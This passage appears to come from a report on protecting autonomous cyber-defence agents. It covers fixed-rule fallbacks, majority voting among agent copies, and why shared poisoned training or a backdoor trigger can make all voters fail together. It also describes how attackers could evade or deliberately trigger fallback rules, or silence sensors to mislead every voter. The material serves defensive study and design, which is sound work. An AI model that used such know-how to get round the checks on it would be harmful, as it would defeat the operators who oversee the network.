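The agencies advise designers to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This may be unsafe for a defence agent, because the intruder can continue while the agent does nothing. The network needs a fallback, such as a fixed set of rules that takes over whenever operators suspend the agent or the agent exceeds its limits. One rule might isolate a workstation for ten minutes after two different sensors report an intrusion.

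Fixed rules don't learn from events, so an attacker cannot poison them that way. They can also perform well, as Nyberg and Johnson's simple blocking rule did on larger attack graphs. But an attacker who discovers the rules can work around them or deliberately trigger them, and may get the learning agent suspended in order to face the rules instead. Operators should therefore test the fallback rules against intruders who know them.

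Voting is another protection. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, suggest running three implementations of an agent and taking the action that the majority chooses. If each makes the wrong choice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.05 this is about 0.7 per cent, so voting makes the defence about seven times more reliable.

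The calculation does not hold if the three agents learned from the same poisoned events. Suppose each agent still fails in 5 per cent of cases, but in 4 per cent of cases all three fail together because they learned the same false lesson. The majority then fails in just over 4 per cent of cases, so voting helps very little. If the shared lesson is a backdoor, the attacker can present the trigger and make all three fail at once.

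Training the copies from different random starting points would not remove this problem, because the same records push them all towards the same wrong action. Using different algorithms may not be enough either, since false readings made for one algorithm in Han and colleagues' experiments also misled the other.

Kott, Thomas and colleagues give an example of shared logic causing a failure without any poisoning. Several network gateways each learn to slow down when one source suddenly sends more traffic. In an emergency they all slow down at once, when the network most needs them. The researchers suggest giving such devices different decision logic, so that they judge a situation differently, as people in a group do.

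For a poisoned defence agent, the voters also need different training data. COPA divides stored episodes among separate policies, but an attacker who stages enough misleading events can get them into most of the groups. Operators could instead combine the repaired agent with a frozen checkpoint from before the suspected poisoning and a set of fixed rules. All three would still rely on the same telemetry, so an intruder who silenced a sensor could mislead them all. The checkpoint and the rules may also be out of date, and could outvote the one agent that has learned to stop a new exploit. When the voters disagree and there is time, it may therefore be better to call an analyst than to follow the majority.
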